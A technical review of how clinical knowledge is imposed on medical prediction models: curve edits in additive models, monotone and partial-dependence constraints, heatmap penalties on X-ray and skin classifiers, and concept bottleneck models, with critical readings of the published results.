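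A model can also learn the reversed pattern through other features that are not constrained. If the model had included a combined risk score that rises with stage, it could have predicted lower risk from a high score while still satisfying the constraint on stage. Abbas and colleagues removed such combined features before training. Substitutes are harder to spot in hospital records, where wheezing, for example, can stand in for asthma.

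### Editing the curves of an additive model

In an additive model, a clinician can set the size of an effect directly. The model's prediction is

log-odds of the outcome = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve for one feature. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds each curve from boosted trees restricted to that feature. The result is a staircase of many short steps, and anyone can read off how much a given age or temperature adds to the score.

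*Interpretability, Then What?* introduces GAM Changer, a browser tool for editing such models. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, delete its effect, or make it monotone. For the last of these, the tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the monotone staircase closest to the original and gives more weight to steps with more patients. (The same calculation gives 35.2% for all three stages of bladder cancer.)

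In the pneumonia model, predicted risk rose with age until about 100 and then dropped to the level of patients some 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, so the drop may be chance, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians were unwilling to withhold care from centenarians on this evidence, so the team levelled the curve to give the oldest patients the same predicted risk as those slightly younger.

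The edit lowered accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients by 0.0004, or two patients. Both survived, but the edited model predicted they would die. The edit affected only 28 patients, so it made the model wrong about 7% of them. Because overall accuracy hides such errors, the tool also reports accuracy for the affected patients alone. It showed that this group contained a disproportionate number of women. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so the figures may not hold for new patients.

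The team's edit for asthma gave asthmatics an average risk, which removed the feature's effect just as the constraint removed the effect of stage. The researchers call the edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. In this kind of model, a clinician could set the effect above zero, but would need evidence from elsewhere to decide how high.

Editing one feature's curve leaves the others unchanged. If the model had attributed the benefit of early intensive care partly to asthma and partly to chronic lung disease, editing one curve would correct only part of the error. Retraining with a constraint lets the other curves adjust, which can improve accuracy but can also move the unwanted pattern into them.

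Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model liked it but disagreed about when to use it. One thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected trend. Another worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted. The tool records every edit and lets users give a reason for it, so a reviewer can at least see who changed what.

### Effects that change direction

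Many measurements are dangerous at both ends of their range. Very low blood pressure can mean shock, and very high blood pressure damages organs. Constraining predicted risk to only rise or only fall across the whole range of such a measurement is wrong and can do serious harm.

Suppose a third of patients have low blood pressure, a third normal and a third high, with death rates of 30%, 10% and 20%. If a developer requires that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, the closest rates the model can predict are 20% for all three groups, so it can no longer use blood pressure to distinguish a patient in shock from a healthy one. If the developer instead requires that predicted risk never rises with blood pressure, the closest rates are 30%, 15% and 15%. The model then still identifies low pressure as dangerous but misses the real difference in risk between normal and high pressure.

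Developers can avoid this by constraining only part of the range. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes how a physician did so with a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, based on 26,564 patients. The curve for breathing rate was correctly U-shaped but fluctuated on the right-hand side. The physician made it monotone only between 7 and 40 breaths a minute above normal for the child's age. A straight line over the same range would have erased a plateau between 8 and 28, which the physician judged to be real because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis.

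The curve for systolic blood pressure was harder to judge. Predicted risk peaked at about 15 mmHg below normal and then fell at lower pressures, contrary to what physicians expect. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings more than 20 mmHg below normal, and many of these were probably measurement errors. The physician levelled this part of the curve at a high risk anyway. This will cause false alarms when a reading is wrong, but in sepsis a missed case is worse. The researchers might have edited the curve in the other direction for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger.

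With boosted trees, a developer can get a similar effect by replacing blood pressure with two features, the distance above normal and the distance below normal, and requiring that risk never falls as either increases. The developer then has to choose the normal value, and the textbook value may be wrong. In the sepsis model, risk was lowest about 5 breaths a minute below the supposed normal rate. The researchers think the model was right, because healthy adults breathe 12 to 15 times a minute, although the official normal range runs up to 20. Using the textbook value would have forced the model to treat some healthy breathing rates as slightly dangerous.

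### Constraining a network's average response

An ordinary neural network has no splits to reject and no separate curves to redraw. Some network designs are monotone by construction, but Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, propose a soft constraint that works with ordinary networks and allows any shape, including a U. It acts on partial dependence, the model's average output when one feature has the same value for everyone:

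PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, other features of patient i)

For example, the partial dependence at a blood pressure of 90 is the model's average prediction when every patient's pressure is set to 90 and their other findings are left unchanged. Vallon and colleagues drew their erratic curves for PSA and stage this way.

Training then minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average of (PD(v) − h(v))²

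where h is the curve that experts expect and λ lies between 0 and 1. The experts don't have to know the exact curve. They can supply a shape with unknown numbers, such as h(v) = a + c log v, and the software estimates a and c. It first fits them to the recorded outcomes and trains the network towards the resulting curve. Every 50 passes through the data, it adjusts a and c to match the network's current average response, and then continues training the network.

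Claes and colleagues tested the method only on predicting quantities, and on no medical data. In one experiment, networks predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, with the constraint that strength should rise with the logarithm of age. The constraint reduced errors most with 25 training samples, and the advantage had disappeared by 100. This resembles the prostate result, where constraints helped only with very few patients.

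The gains were much larger outside the range of the training data. When the networks were trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older samples, the unconstrained ones did badly. Enforcing the curve only at ages in the training data helped little and sometimes made things worse. Enforcing it at evenly spaced points across the full age range brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. A medical counterpart might be a hospital whose patients are older than any in the training records, though nobody has yet tested the method on such a case.

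Constraining the networks to the wrong shape, a square root instead of a logarithm, removed their advantage over unconstrained networks within the training range. Beyond 15 days, the constrained networks still did much better, presumably because even a rough idea of the trend helps.

Estimating c from data is risky for a medical classifier. If the software fits c to records like those of the bladder cancer trial, c will be negative, and the penalty will push the network towards predicting that advanced tumours are less likely to return. Clinicians would have to set the sign of c, and preferably a minimum size. With a positive minimum, the penalty would also discourage the network from ignoring the feature, which a monotone constraint cannot do. Claes and colleagues suggest that their method should also make a network use the chosen feature instead of others correlated with it.

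However, the penalty controls only the average effect. If a rise in some measurement adds 30 points of risk for half the patients and removes 10 points for the other half, the average risk rises by 10 points. The network can then match the experts' curve while getting the direction of the effect wrong for half the patients. Claes and colleagues want to try constraining the curves of individual patients in future work. A developer can already find such cases by worsening one feature at a time for each patient, as Abbas and colleagues did, and checking whose predicted risk falls.

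## Penalties that keep image classifiers on the diagnostic region

The constraints described so far act on named features such as tumour stage or blood pressure. A chest X-ray has perhaps a million pixels and no named features, and clinicians cannot say whether a single pixel should raise or lower the predicted risk. They can usually locate the critical finding, though. If a radiologist draws a box around an enlarged heart, the developer can penalise a network for basing that diagnosis on anything outside the box.

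### The training loop

For each training image, the software needs the pixels, the diagnosis and a mask, which is a second grid with a 1 wherever the diagnostic region is and a 0 everywhere else. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network predicts the diagnosis from the whole image.
2. The software computes an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction.
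3. It measures how much of the heat lies outside the mask. This is the penalty.
4. It adds λ times the penalty to the prediction error and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the sum smaller.

Suppose the network predicts an 80% risk for a sick patient, which adds 0.22 to the loss, and 40% of the heat is outside the mask. With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds another 0.20. Training can lower the total by raising the predicted risk or by moving heat into the mask. Only training uses the mask, so in the hospital the network receives just the image.

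Most recent studies compute the heatmap with a method called Grad-CAM. A typical image network ends in a coarse grid of cells, and for each cell it holds one number per visual pattern that it has learned to detect. Grad-CAM combines them:

heat of a cell = max(0, Σ weight of pattern × strength of pattern in that cell)

A pattern's weight is how much the disease score would rise, on average over the cells, if the pattern became slightly stronger. The heat therefore contains a derivative, so training on it exactly requires second derivatives, which take extra memory and time to compute. Some developers avoid this by treating the weights as constants.

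### Where the penalties come from

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a simpler map than Grad-CAM, the gradient of the prediction with respect to each pixel. This is how fast the prediction changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter. Their penalty is

Σ over images, Σ over pixels outside the region, of (∂/∂x Σ log p)²

where x is the pixel's brightness and the inner sum runs over the predicted probabilities p of all possible diagnoses. They chose to shrink the gradients outside the region instead of enlarging those inside, because nobody knows in advance how large the right ones should be. The penalty therefore doesn't force the network to use the region. The prediction error has to do that.

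For a yes-or-no diagnosis with predicted risk p and log-odds z, the derivative in the brackets is (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x. Squaring it multiplies the penalty by (1 − 2p)², which is 0.96 at a risk of 99%, 0.04 at 60% and zero at 50%. A network can therefore use a corner marker almost without penalty when its predicted risk is close to 50%. Penalising the gradient of p instead would weaken the penalty for confident predictions, because that gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Ross and colleagues report that using the logarithm worked best in practice.

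"Right for the Right Reasons" (2017) did not test its penalty on medical images. In its main image experiment, each handwritten digit had a grey square in one corner, whose shade gave away the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test set, against 96% on digits without squares, and penalising reliance on the squares restored the lost accuracy. The paper's one medical experiment was artificial, combining 100 cases from a table of breast tumour measurements with measurements of iris flowers as a false clue. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test cases. Networks trained with the penalty did about equally well with or without them.

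In a smaller experiment, Ross and colleagues built tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. When a penalty discouraged it from relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule, so the penalty led to a near-optimal model that repeated ordinary training had missed.

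Gradients describe only small changes, which can hide a pixel's importance. Suppose a network's output is twice a pixel's brightness up to a brightness of 0.5 and stays at 1 above that. At full brightness the gradient is zero, even though the output would fall to 0 if the pixel were black. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, solve this with expected gradients:

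attribution of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

Here f is the network's output, x is the patient's image, x′ is a random training image and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in random proportions and averages the gradients at those blends. In the example, if the comparison pixel is black, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path from x′ to x and 0 over the second, so the pixel gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. As with SHAP, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. One random blend per image at each training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

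Erion and colleagues also worked without region masks, penalising differences in attribution between neighbouring pixels. On a standard set of everyday photographs, this made networks more robust to added noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.93 to 0.85, partly because they chose λ while allowing accuracy to fall by up to 10%. They also tested penalties on the records of 13,000 people. With only 100 training patients, models trained with a penalty that concentrated attribution on a few features predicted ten-year survival better than models trained with the other penalties they tried.

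Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, did train on medical images. Their penalty, CDEP, is based on contextual decomposition, which follows a group of pixels through the network. At every layer it splits the numbers into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from everything else. At the end the two parts still add up to the network's score, and the penalty is

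λ × Σ |contribution of the group − target|

with a target of zero for anything the network should ignore. The software computes the contributions on the way to the prediction, so it needs no derivatives of derivatives. It can also penalise a group of pixels differently from its members. In one test, the colour of a digit gave away the answer in training and misled the network afterwards. Colour is visible in a single pixel but shape is not, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while neither of the two older penalties did better than guessing. Even 31% is a poor score for reading digits, so the colour still had a strong influence.

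The medical test used 21,654 skin photographs. About half of the benign lesions had a colourful patch next to them, and none of the cancers did. Rieger and colleagues penalised any contribution from the patches and averaged three runs:

| Training | AUC on images without patches | AUC on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, with patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
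| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The network that ignored the patches lost no accuracy on the full test set, even though a patch there still guaranteed that the lesion was benign. The patched lesions were probably easy to recognise as benign anyway, since a network trained without patched images also reached 0.93. The shortcut therefore added almost no accuracy even where it held. CDEP's advantage over leaving out the patched images was only 0.01.

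The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small training batches and kept them from searching more widely for good settings. They also said expected gradients was too slow to try on these images, but Erion and colleagues, who developed that method, attribute the reported difference in speed to errors in how Rieger's team implemented it.

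### Explanation penalties on chest X-rays

Two studies from 2026 used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around each abnormality. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (May 2026), Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 DenseNet-121 networks, each for one of seven findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They compared penalty strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their penalty is the share of the hottest half of the Grad-CAM map that falls outside the boxes. It doesn't measure how much of a box the heat fills, because the boxes contain a lot of normal tissue.

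With the weakest penalty, the best validation accuracy for fluid around the lungs was about one percentage point lower than without the penalty. Across all findings and versions of the penalty, median test accuracy stayed about the same as the penalty strength λ rose, but the mean gradually fell and the results varied more. The strong penalty evidently reduced accuracy in a minority of the networks. The study has no test in which a shortcut stops working, so it can't show whether the lost accuracy came from a shortcut or from useful context.

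As λ increased, the share of all heat inside the boxes rose, but the share of the hottest half inside the boxes, which the penalty is meant to increase, fell. Faruqui and Dubey attribute this fall to the broader maps of weakly penalised networks, which overlap more boxes. That explains why those networks touched more of the boxes, but not why a larger share of their hottest area was inside. The penalty's formula may be the cause. As published, it counts pixels above a cutoff, and a tiny change to the network usually leaves that count unchanged, so the penalty gives training no gradient to follow. The software may have used a smoother version.

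In October, the same two researchers moved to a single network that detects 14 abnormalities at once. One X-ray can show both an enlarged heart and scarred lungs, and with a shared mask the network could base the heart diagnosis on the scars without a penalty. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, therefore compute a separate heatmap for each abnormality in the image and compare it only with the boxes for that abnormality:

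penalty for one finding = 1 − (strong heat inside its boxes / all strong heat)

Heat counts as strong if it is at least half of the map's maximum. The penalty is averaged within each abnormality first and then across abnormalities, so common findings do not dominate. The experiments used 12,000 training images and 1,500 test images, and compared no penalty with ten values of λ up to 1 in four networks. One network, EfficientNet-B1, is convolutional, which means it scans the image with small filters. The other three are transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compare them.

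| Network | Share of heat inside the boxes, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | F1 score, λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Alignment and F1 both rose in three networks, but not in proportion. EfficientNet-B1 had nearly the largest gain in alignment and almost no gain in F1. Most of the gain in alignment came from raising λ from 0 to 0.1. Above 0.1, F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 in each network, which is as large as the differences in the table. Faruqui and Dubey trained each setting only once, so the safest reading is that the penalty moved the heatmaps a great deal and reduced accuracy little or not at all. Average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images for each finding without a fixed threshold, also rose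 in the same three networks, by 0.034 to 0.069.

In both studies, only images with the disease have boxes, so the penalty applies only to them. It therefore misses shortcuts that indicate health. The patches in the skin photographs appear only beside benign lesions, so a penalty applied only to images of cancer would not have discouraged the classifier from using them. A Grad-CAM map for cancer would also miss the patches, because Grad-CAM sets negative contributions to zero.

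### Masks without radiologists

Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, published in July, replace the radiologist with a segmentation model, a large pretrained network that outlines whatever a text prompt names, such as "lungs". Their method, Locus, also has a more lenient penalty:

penalty = max(0, average heat outside the mask − average heat inside it)

The penalty is zero when the average heat inside the diagnostic region is at least as high as the average outside. For example, if the region covers 20% of the image and the average heat is 0.5 inside and 0.4 outside, there is no penalty, even though 76% of the total heat is outside because that area is four times as large. Hossain and colleagues made the penalty lenient on purpose, since the surroundings can carry diagnostic information and the automatic masks are often rough.

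The Locus experiments used eight datasets, including skin photographs, X-rays, tissue slides, breast ultrasound and moving MRI images of the heart. The paper gives full accuracy tables for six of them, with three convolutional networks tested on each. Locus was more accurate than ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by 1.1 to 9.6 percentage points. The largest gain was on bone tumours, from 81.9% to 91.5%.

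Gains this large from such a mild penalty call for some caution. Hossain and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. They tested five settings of λ on breast ultrasound, and two did no better than ordinary training. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 98 images, in which case the best setting classified one more image correctly than ordinary training did. They also judged alignment only by looking at example heatmaps, so the study cannot show whether larger gains in alignment went with larger gains in accuracy.

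In the same tables, Hossain and colleagues compare the penalty with a hard constraint, blacking out everything outside the mask before training. Accuracy rose for bone tumours in all three networks but fell by up to 7.2 points for skin lesions and tissue slides in all three. Either the surroundings held useful information or the automatic masks had cut away part of the lesion, and both are good reasons to prefer a penalty to deletion.

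### Labour and error in the masks

Radiologists need time to draw a box around every finding in every image, and even more time to trace exact outlines. Boxes are inaccurate mostly because they are too large, since a rectangle around a slanted or branching lesion includes healthy tissue. Combining several readers' boxes covers findings that one reader missed but enlarges the region further. Some boxes are too small, however. Faruqui and Dubey found that boxes for scarring and thickening of the lung lining were much smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, so even a well-placed heatmap extended past the box and looked misaligned.

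Developers may not need a mask for every image. In the experiment with two rules, Ross and colleagues had to annotate about 5% of the training images to make the network switch rules. When they put annotated images into every training batch, 50 images (0.2%) were enough. Medical images are far more varied, so the share that needs annotation would probably be higher.

Eye tracking would take less of the radiologist's time than drawing boxes, because a camera can record gaze during ordinary work. The recording would be harder to interpret than a box, though. Radiologists also look at places that turn out to be normal, and they can recognise a large abnormality at a glance. When an image has several findings, gaze alone does not show which one the radiologist was considering.

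Automatic segmentation needs almost no labour beyond writing the prompt, but it makes larger mistakes. The model that Hossain and colleagues used often outlined only one lung when prompted for both, so they cut the image into tiles, prompted the model on each tile and joined the results. This recovered the second lung but broke up the outlines of some skin lesions. Both approaches failed on images with low contrast, hair or ruler marks. In 17 of 18 comparisons, Locus still outperformed another method that aligns heatmaps with experts' masks. That method also used a stricter penalty, so the result does not show that automatic masks are as good as expert ones.

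A developer can also mark what the network should ignore. Rieger and colleagues found the patches by splitting each photograph into segments and picking out those with colours unlike typical white skin. This takes almost no effort, but on darker skin the rule could easily pick out the skin or the lesion itself, and training would then teach the network to ignore the evidence it needs.

When nobody knows what to mask, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, then training another with a penalty for relying on the pixels the first one relied on most. On the images with grey squares, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks relies on the right features.

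### When the sign lies outside the region

A mask that outlines the lesion perfectly can still leave out diagnostic evidence. A collapsed lung can pull the windpipe to one side, and a radiologist who notices the shift will use it, but the mask may cover only the collapsed part. Training then penalizes the network for using the windpipe too. A strict penalty would lower accuracy by removing real diagnostic information rather than shortcuts.

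Hossain and colleagues raise a similar problem with tumours under the microscope, where it is unclear whether the mask should include the surrounding tissue. A narrow prompt could push the network away from evidence that pathologists use. Some diagnoses have no particular location, and a region penalty is of little use for them. Before drawing any masks, it makes sense to ask clinicians which distant signs they would accept as evidence, and to include those places. The penalty also can't distinguish a sign from a shortcut when both are inside the mask.

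### A better heatmap with the same reliance

A more serious objection is that the penalty acts on the heatmap, which may poorly reflect what the network relies on. Each cell in the last grid of a deep network combines information from a wide area of the image. Training could therefore move the heat to a cell over the lungs without reducing the influence of a marker in the corner. The penalty would decrease, but the network would still fail when the marker changed.

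A classifier's heatmaps can change without much change in its predictions. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered image classifiers so that standard heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, while accuracy on everyday photographs fell by only about two percentage points. They did this deliberately, and ordinary penalised training may never produce such a classifier. Still, a reassuring heatmap is not enough to show that a classifier relies on the right region.

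In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network relies on. They started with artificial images containing one or two crosses. The position of a small box in a bottom corner indicated the correct class in the training images and the opposite class in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of test images from different classes in the wrong order.

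They then trained a network on images in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses. The shuffling prevented the network from learning to use the box, and it classified the unshuffled test images well. Yet its heatmaps still highlighted the box, so a clinician relying on them would have rejected a sound network. On the same images, the gradient penalty and a closely related penalty improved both the heatmaps and the test results. They moved the highlighting to the crosses and kept the network from depending on the box, although training was unstable and neither penalty reached the best accuracy.

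Viviano and colleagues used public data to build two tasks on real X-rays in which the disease was correlated with either the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, then changed this correlation in the test images. Penalising the use of anything outside the experts' masks improved accuracy on those test images. But the networks whose heatmaps agreed best with the masks were not reliably the most accurate.

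Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of such failures may not be confined to one part of the image. One hospital's scanner can produce slightly different contrast or noise across the whole image, including the lungs. A network can then recognise the hospital from the lungs alone, while its heatmap highlights only the lungs, as intended. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the penalties help, perhaps simply by making it harder to fit coincidental patterns, but a developer can't tell from a heatmap whether they have worked.

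Similarly, in the Locus results for X-rays and ultrasound, the heatmaps of the ordinary ResNet, one of the convolutional networks, already looked much like those of the penalised one. Yet when Hossain and colleagues blurred X-rays or added noise, the ordinary ResNet lost accuracy sharply and the penalised one lost less. If the heatmaps already highlighted the right region, the penalty should have been close to zero for much of the training, so the benefit must have come from early in training or from chance differences between two runs.

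### Altering the image inside and outside the region

Developers can test what a classifier relies on, without a heatmap, by changing the image and measuring how the predictions change. Suppose two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.90. When the developer shuffles the pixels outside the lungs, the first falls to 0.88 and the second to 0.70. The second classifier was relying on the background, even if its heatmap was hottest over the lungs. The developer can also shuffle the pixels inside the lungs. If the AUC is still 0.80, much of the prediction comes from outside them.

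This is the image version of a permutation test, so some of the fall in accuracy may again occur because the altered inputs look unusual. Blacking out a region introduces a large dark shape, while shuffling keeps the overall brightness the same. Viviano and colleagues made their occlusion maps by blacking out one square of a 15 by 15 grid at a time and recording how much the network's output changed, which limits each change to a small area. Swapping in the background of another patient's X-ray would look more natural, though it can leave visible seams.

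The altered area must not reveal the diagnosis. If only sick patients have boxes, a scrambled rectangle identifies a sick patient, and the classifier may seem to do well even with no lesion visible. The developer should scramble areas of the same size and position in healthy patients' images, or use a region that everyone has, such as the lungs.

When the shortcut is a known object, a more natural test is to change that object alone. Ross and colleagues randomised the shade of the grey squares, and Rieger and colleagues tested separately on photographs without patches. Neither test depends on a heatmap. None of the three 2026 studies altered only the inside or only the outside of the diagnostic region in its test images, so they show that a penalty can shift the heat in a heatmap with little loss of accuracy, but not that it changed what the networks rely on.

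Developers can also put the alteration into the training loss. Viviano and colleagues did so with a penalty they call ActDiff:

λ × distance between the network's internal numbers for the original image and for a copy with the background shuffled

If the two sets of numbers are equal, the background has no effect on the prediction beyond what a random shuffle preserves, such as its average brightness. The penalty therefore directly targets the network's reliance on the background. It needs the same masks as the other methods, and the network learned the cross-counting task when trained with it. But it can't remove a scanner's traces from inside the lungs. Neither shuffling test would detect those traces, and finding them requires images from a different scanner.

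## Models that diagnose through named clinical findings

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of findings that clinicians have named, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. This restricts what the model can use as evidence, whereas a region penalty restricts only where a network finds its evidence. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models identified arthritis by first predicting X-ray signs such as a narrowed joint space.

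### From image to findings to diagnosis

The model has two parts. An image network g gives each finding a score between 0 and 1, and a final step f, often a weighted sum, turns the scores into a diagnosis:

predicted diagnosis = f(g(image))

A developer who trains the parts in sequence first fits g to the findings that clinicians have marked on the training images, then freezes g and fits f to its scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

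diagnosis error + λ × Σ error on each finding

For yes-or-no findings, both kinds of error are usually measured with cross-entropy. The second term is a soft constraint that ties each score to the finding it is named after. At λ = 0 this constraint disappears, so a score need not track its named finding.

Errors in the final diagnosis can change the finding scores in joint training, but not when the parts are trained in sequence. Joint training may therefore distort a score if doing so reduces the diagnosis error by more than it increases the second term. In practice the choice may matter little. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried both methods on intensive-care records to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. Accuracy was 0.69 with joint training and 0.68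 with sequential training.

A skin-lesion example shows how a clinician can use the design. Suppose a model looks for three signs of melanoma, a blue-white veil, an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks, and combines them as follows:

log-odds of melanoma = −3 + 2.5 × veil + 1.5 × network + 1 × streaks

For one photograph the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. This gives log-odds of 0.75, or a risk of 68%. A dermatologist sees that the "veil" is blue ink from a skin marker and sets its score to 0. The log-odds fall to −1.5 and the risk to 18%, without any retraining. With an ordinary network, the dermatologist could not have recalculated the risk, even if they distrusted the 68%.

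The correction works fully only if the ink affected the diagnosis through the veil score alone. If the ink also raised the pigment network score, part of the error remains.

### Where accuracy is lost

A bottleneck loses accuracy if its list of findings omits one that matters. This is hard to study in patients, because nobody knows the complete list. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore used drawings of robots, where a known rule determined each robot's type from its body parts. An unrestricted network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

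With the complete list of relevant parts, the bottleneck was right 84.5% of the time on its own and 92.0% after the researchers replaced all its part scores with the true values. They then replaced "foot shape" with the six kinds of foot that appeared in the training images, although the test images had ten. Accuracy fell to 77.6%, and correcting every part score raised it only to 85.7%. Even then, the model was right about only 77% of the robots with an unlisted kind of foot, compared with 92% of the others, because correcting scores cannot add a finding that is missing from the list. The *C. difficile* infection model that used only listed risk factors lost much of its accuracy in the same way.

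A longer list of findings helps if its sources are good. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang et al., 2024) uses a language model to compile the list from medical textbooks and research articles. No textbook lists a hospital's marker in the corner of an image as a sign of disease, so a shortcut like this can affect the diagnosis only by changing the score for a legitimate finding.

Accuracy also falls when the image network gets findings wrong, and small errors add up. If a diagnosis depends on 27 findings and the network independently gets each one wrong 1% of the time, 24% of patients have at least one error. Skirzyński and colleagues saw this in a second task, checking the 27 rules of a Sudoku puzzle from a picture. Lowering the image resolution reduced accuracy on each rule by only a few percentage points but raised the share of boards with at least one error from a quarter to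 more than half.

Real medical findings are much harder to detect. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an average F1 score of only 39% for 14 findings on chest X-rays, both for their own model and an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Their final step calls an X-ray abnormal if any of the 14 findings is present. Such a rule would label about half of healthy patients abnormal if each finding had a 5% false-positive rate and the errors were independent.

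A model can make the right diagnosis even when it gets a finding wrong, which makes the problem easy to miss. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary bottleneck model on five sets of medical images, including skin photographs, breast ultrasound and knee X-rays. In 46% of the model's correct diagnoses, at least one of the few findings with the largest weights was wrong.

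Their own method picks findings one at a time, each time choosing the one expected to best separate the remaining possible diagnoses. The image network then labels it present, absent or uncertain. At the end, the method drops any finding that made no real difference. Of its correct diagnoses, 9.6% relied on a wrong finding, compared with 27.1% for the best competing method. It used an average of 2.0 findings instead of 4.7, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer chances to be wrong. Accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary bottleneck.

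The final step can produce a wrong diagnosis even if every finding is right. Suppose a disease is likely when exactly one of two findings is present. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because if each finding alone raises the risk, both together must raise it further. A decision tree could learn the rule, but a large tree is harder for a clinician to check. In the Sudoku task, Skirzyński and colleagues let models pass uncertain boards to a person. For three of the four bottleneck designs, 38% to 49% of those boards were still too uncertain to classify after the person had verified all 27 rules.

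Constraining the final step can also make corrections less useful. In the robot task, the image network could only guess whether a robot had knees. The researchers required the weight for knees to be zero or positive. Because the true effect was negative, training set the weight to zero, much as the monotone constraint removed the effect of tumour stage in the bladder cancer model. Accuracy without corrections rose because the model no longer used a guess, but correcting every part now raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight. A developer who compared accuracy only before corrections would have preferred the constrained model.

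### Measured gaps against unrestricted models

Medical studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report small accuracy gaps between networks with and without a bottleneck. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, compared a breast cancer network with a strict bottleneck built on the same network. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, made the same kind of comparison for six chest X-ray labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, used ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

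| Task | Measure | Unrestricted | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDS from patient records | accuracy | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Breast cancer, ultrasound | AUC | 0.935 | 0.918 |
| Breast cancer, mammography | AUC | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Six labels, chest X-ray | AUC | 0.683 | 0.736 |
| Ejection fraction, heart ultrasound | average error in points (lower is better) | 7.13 | 6.89 |

The ARDS bottleneck could lose little information because most of its findings were standard organ-failure scores, which doctors calculate from the kinds of measurements that the unrestricted models received. The mammography gap is well within the variation between runs, and the ultrasound gap is not much larger than that variation.

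These small gaps may widen on tasks with many possible answers. When Harmanani and colleagues applied the same two designs to photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.0%, even though the bottleneck used 112 attributes.

The chest X-ray bottleneck beat the unrestricted network, but the comparison was biased in its favour. Rafferty and colleagues took both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, by searching for phrases that a radiologist had listed. A report that mentions a mass will often mention suspected cancer too, so the findings predict the label partly because one person wrote both. The bottleneck also learned from 11 findings per image, not just the diagnoses. A fairer comparison would have used an unrestricted network that also learned to predict the same findings as a side task.

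The ejection fraction result calls for similar caution, because a standard video network had an average error of 4.81 points on the same data, far lower than either model in the table. The bottleneck model therefore matched a fairly weak network, and adding a bottleneck to a stronger one might have reduced its accuracy.

### Leakage

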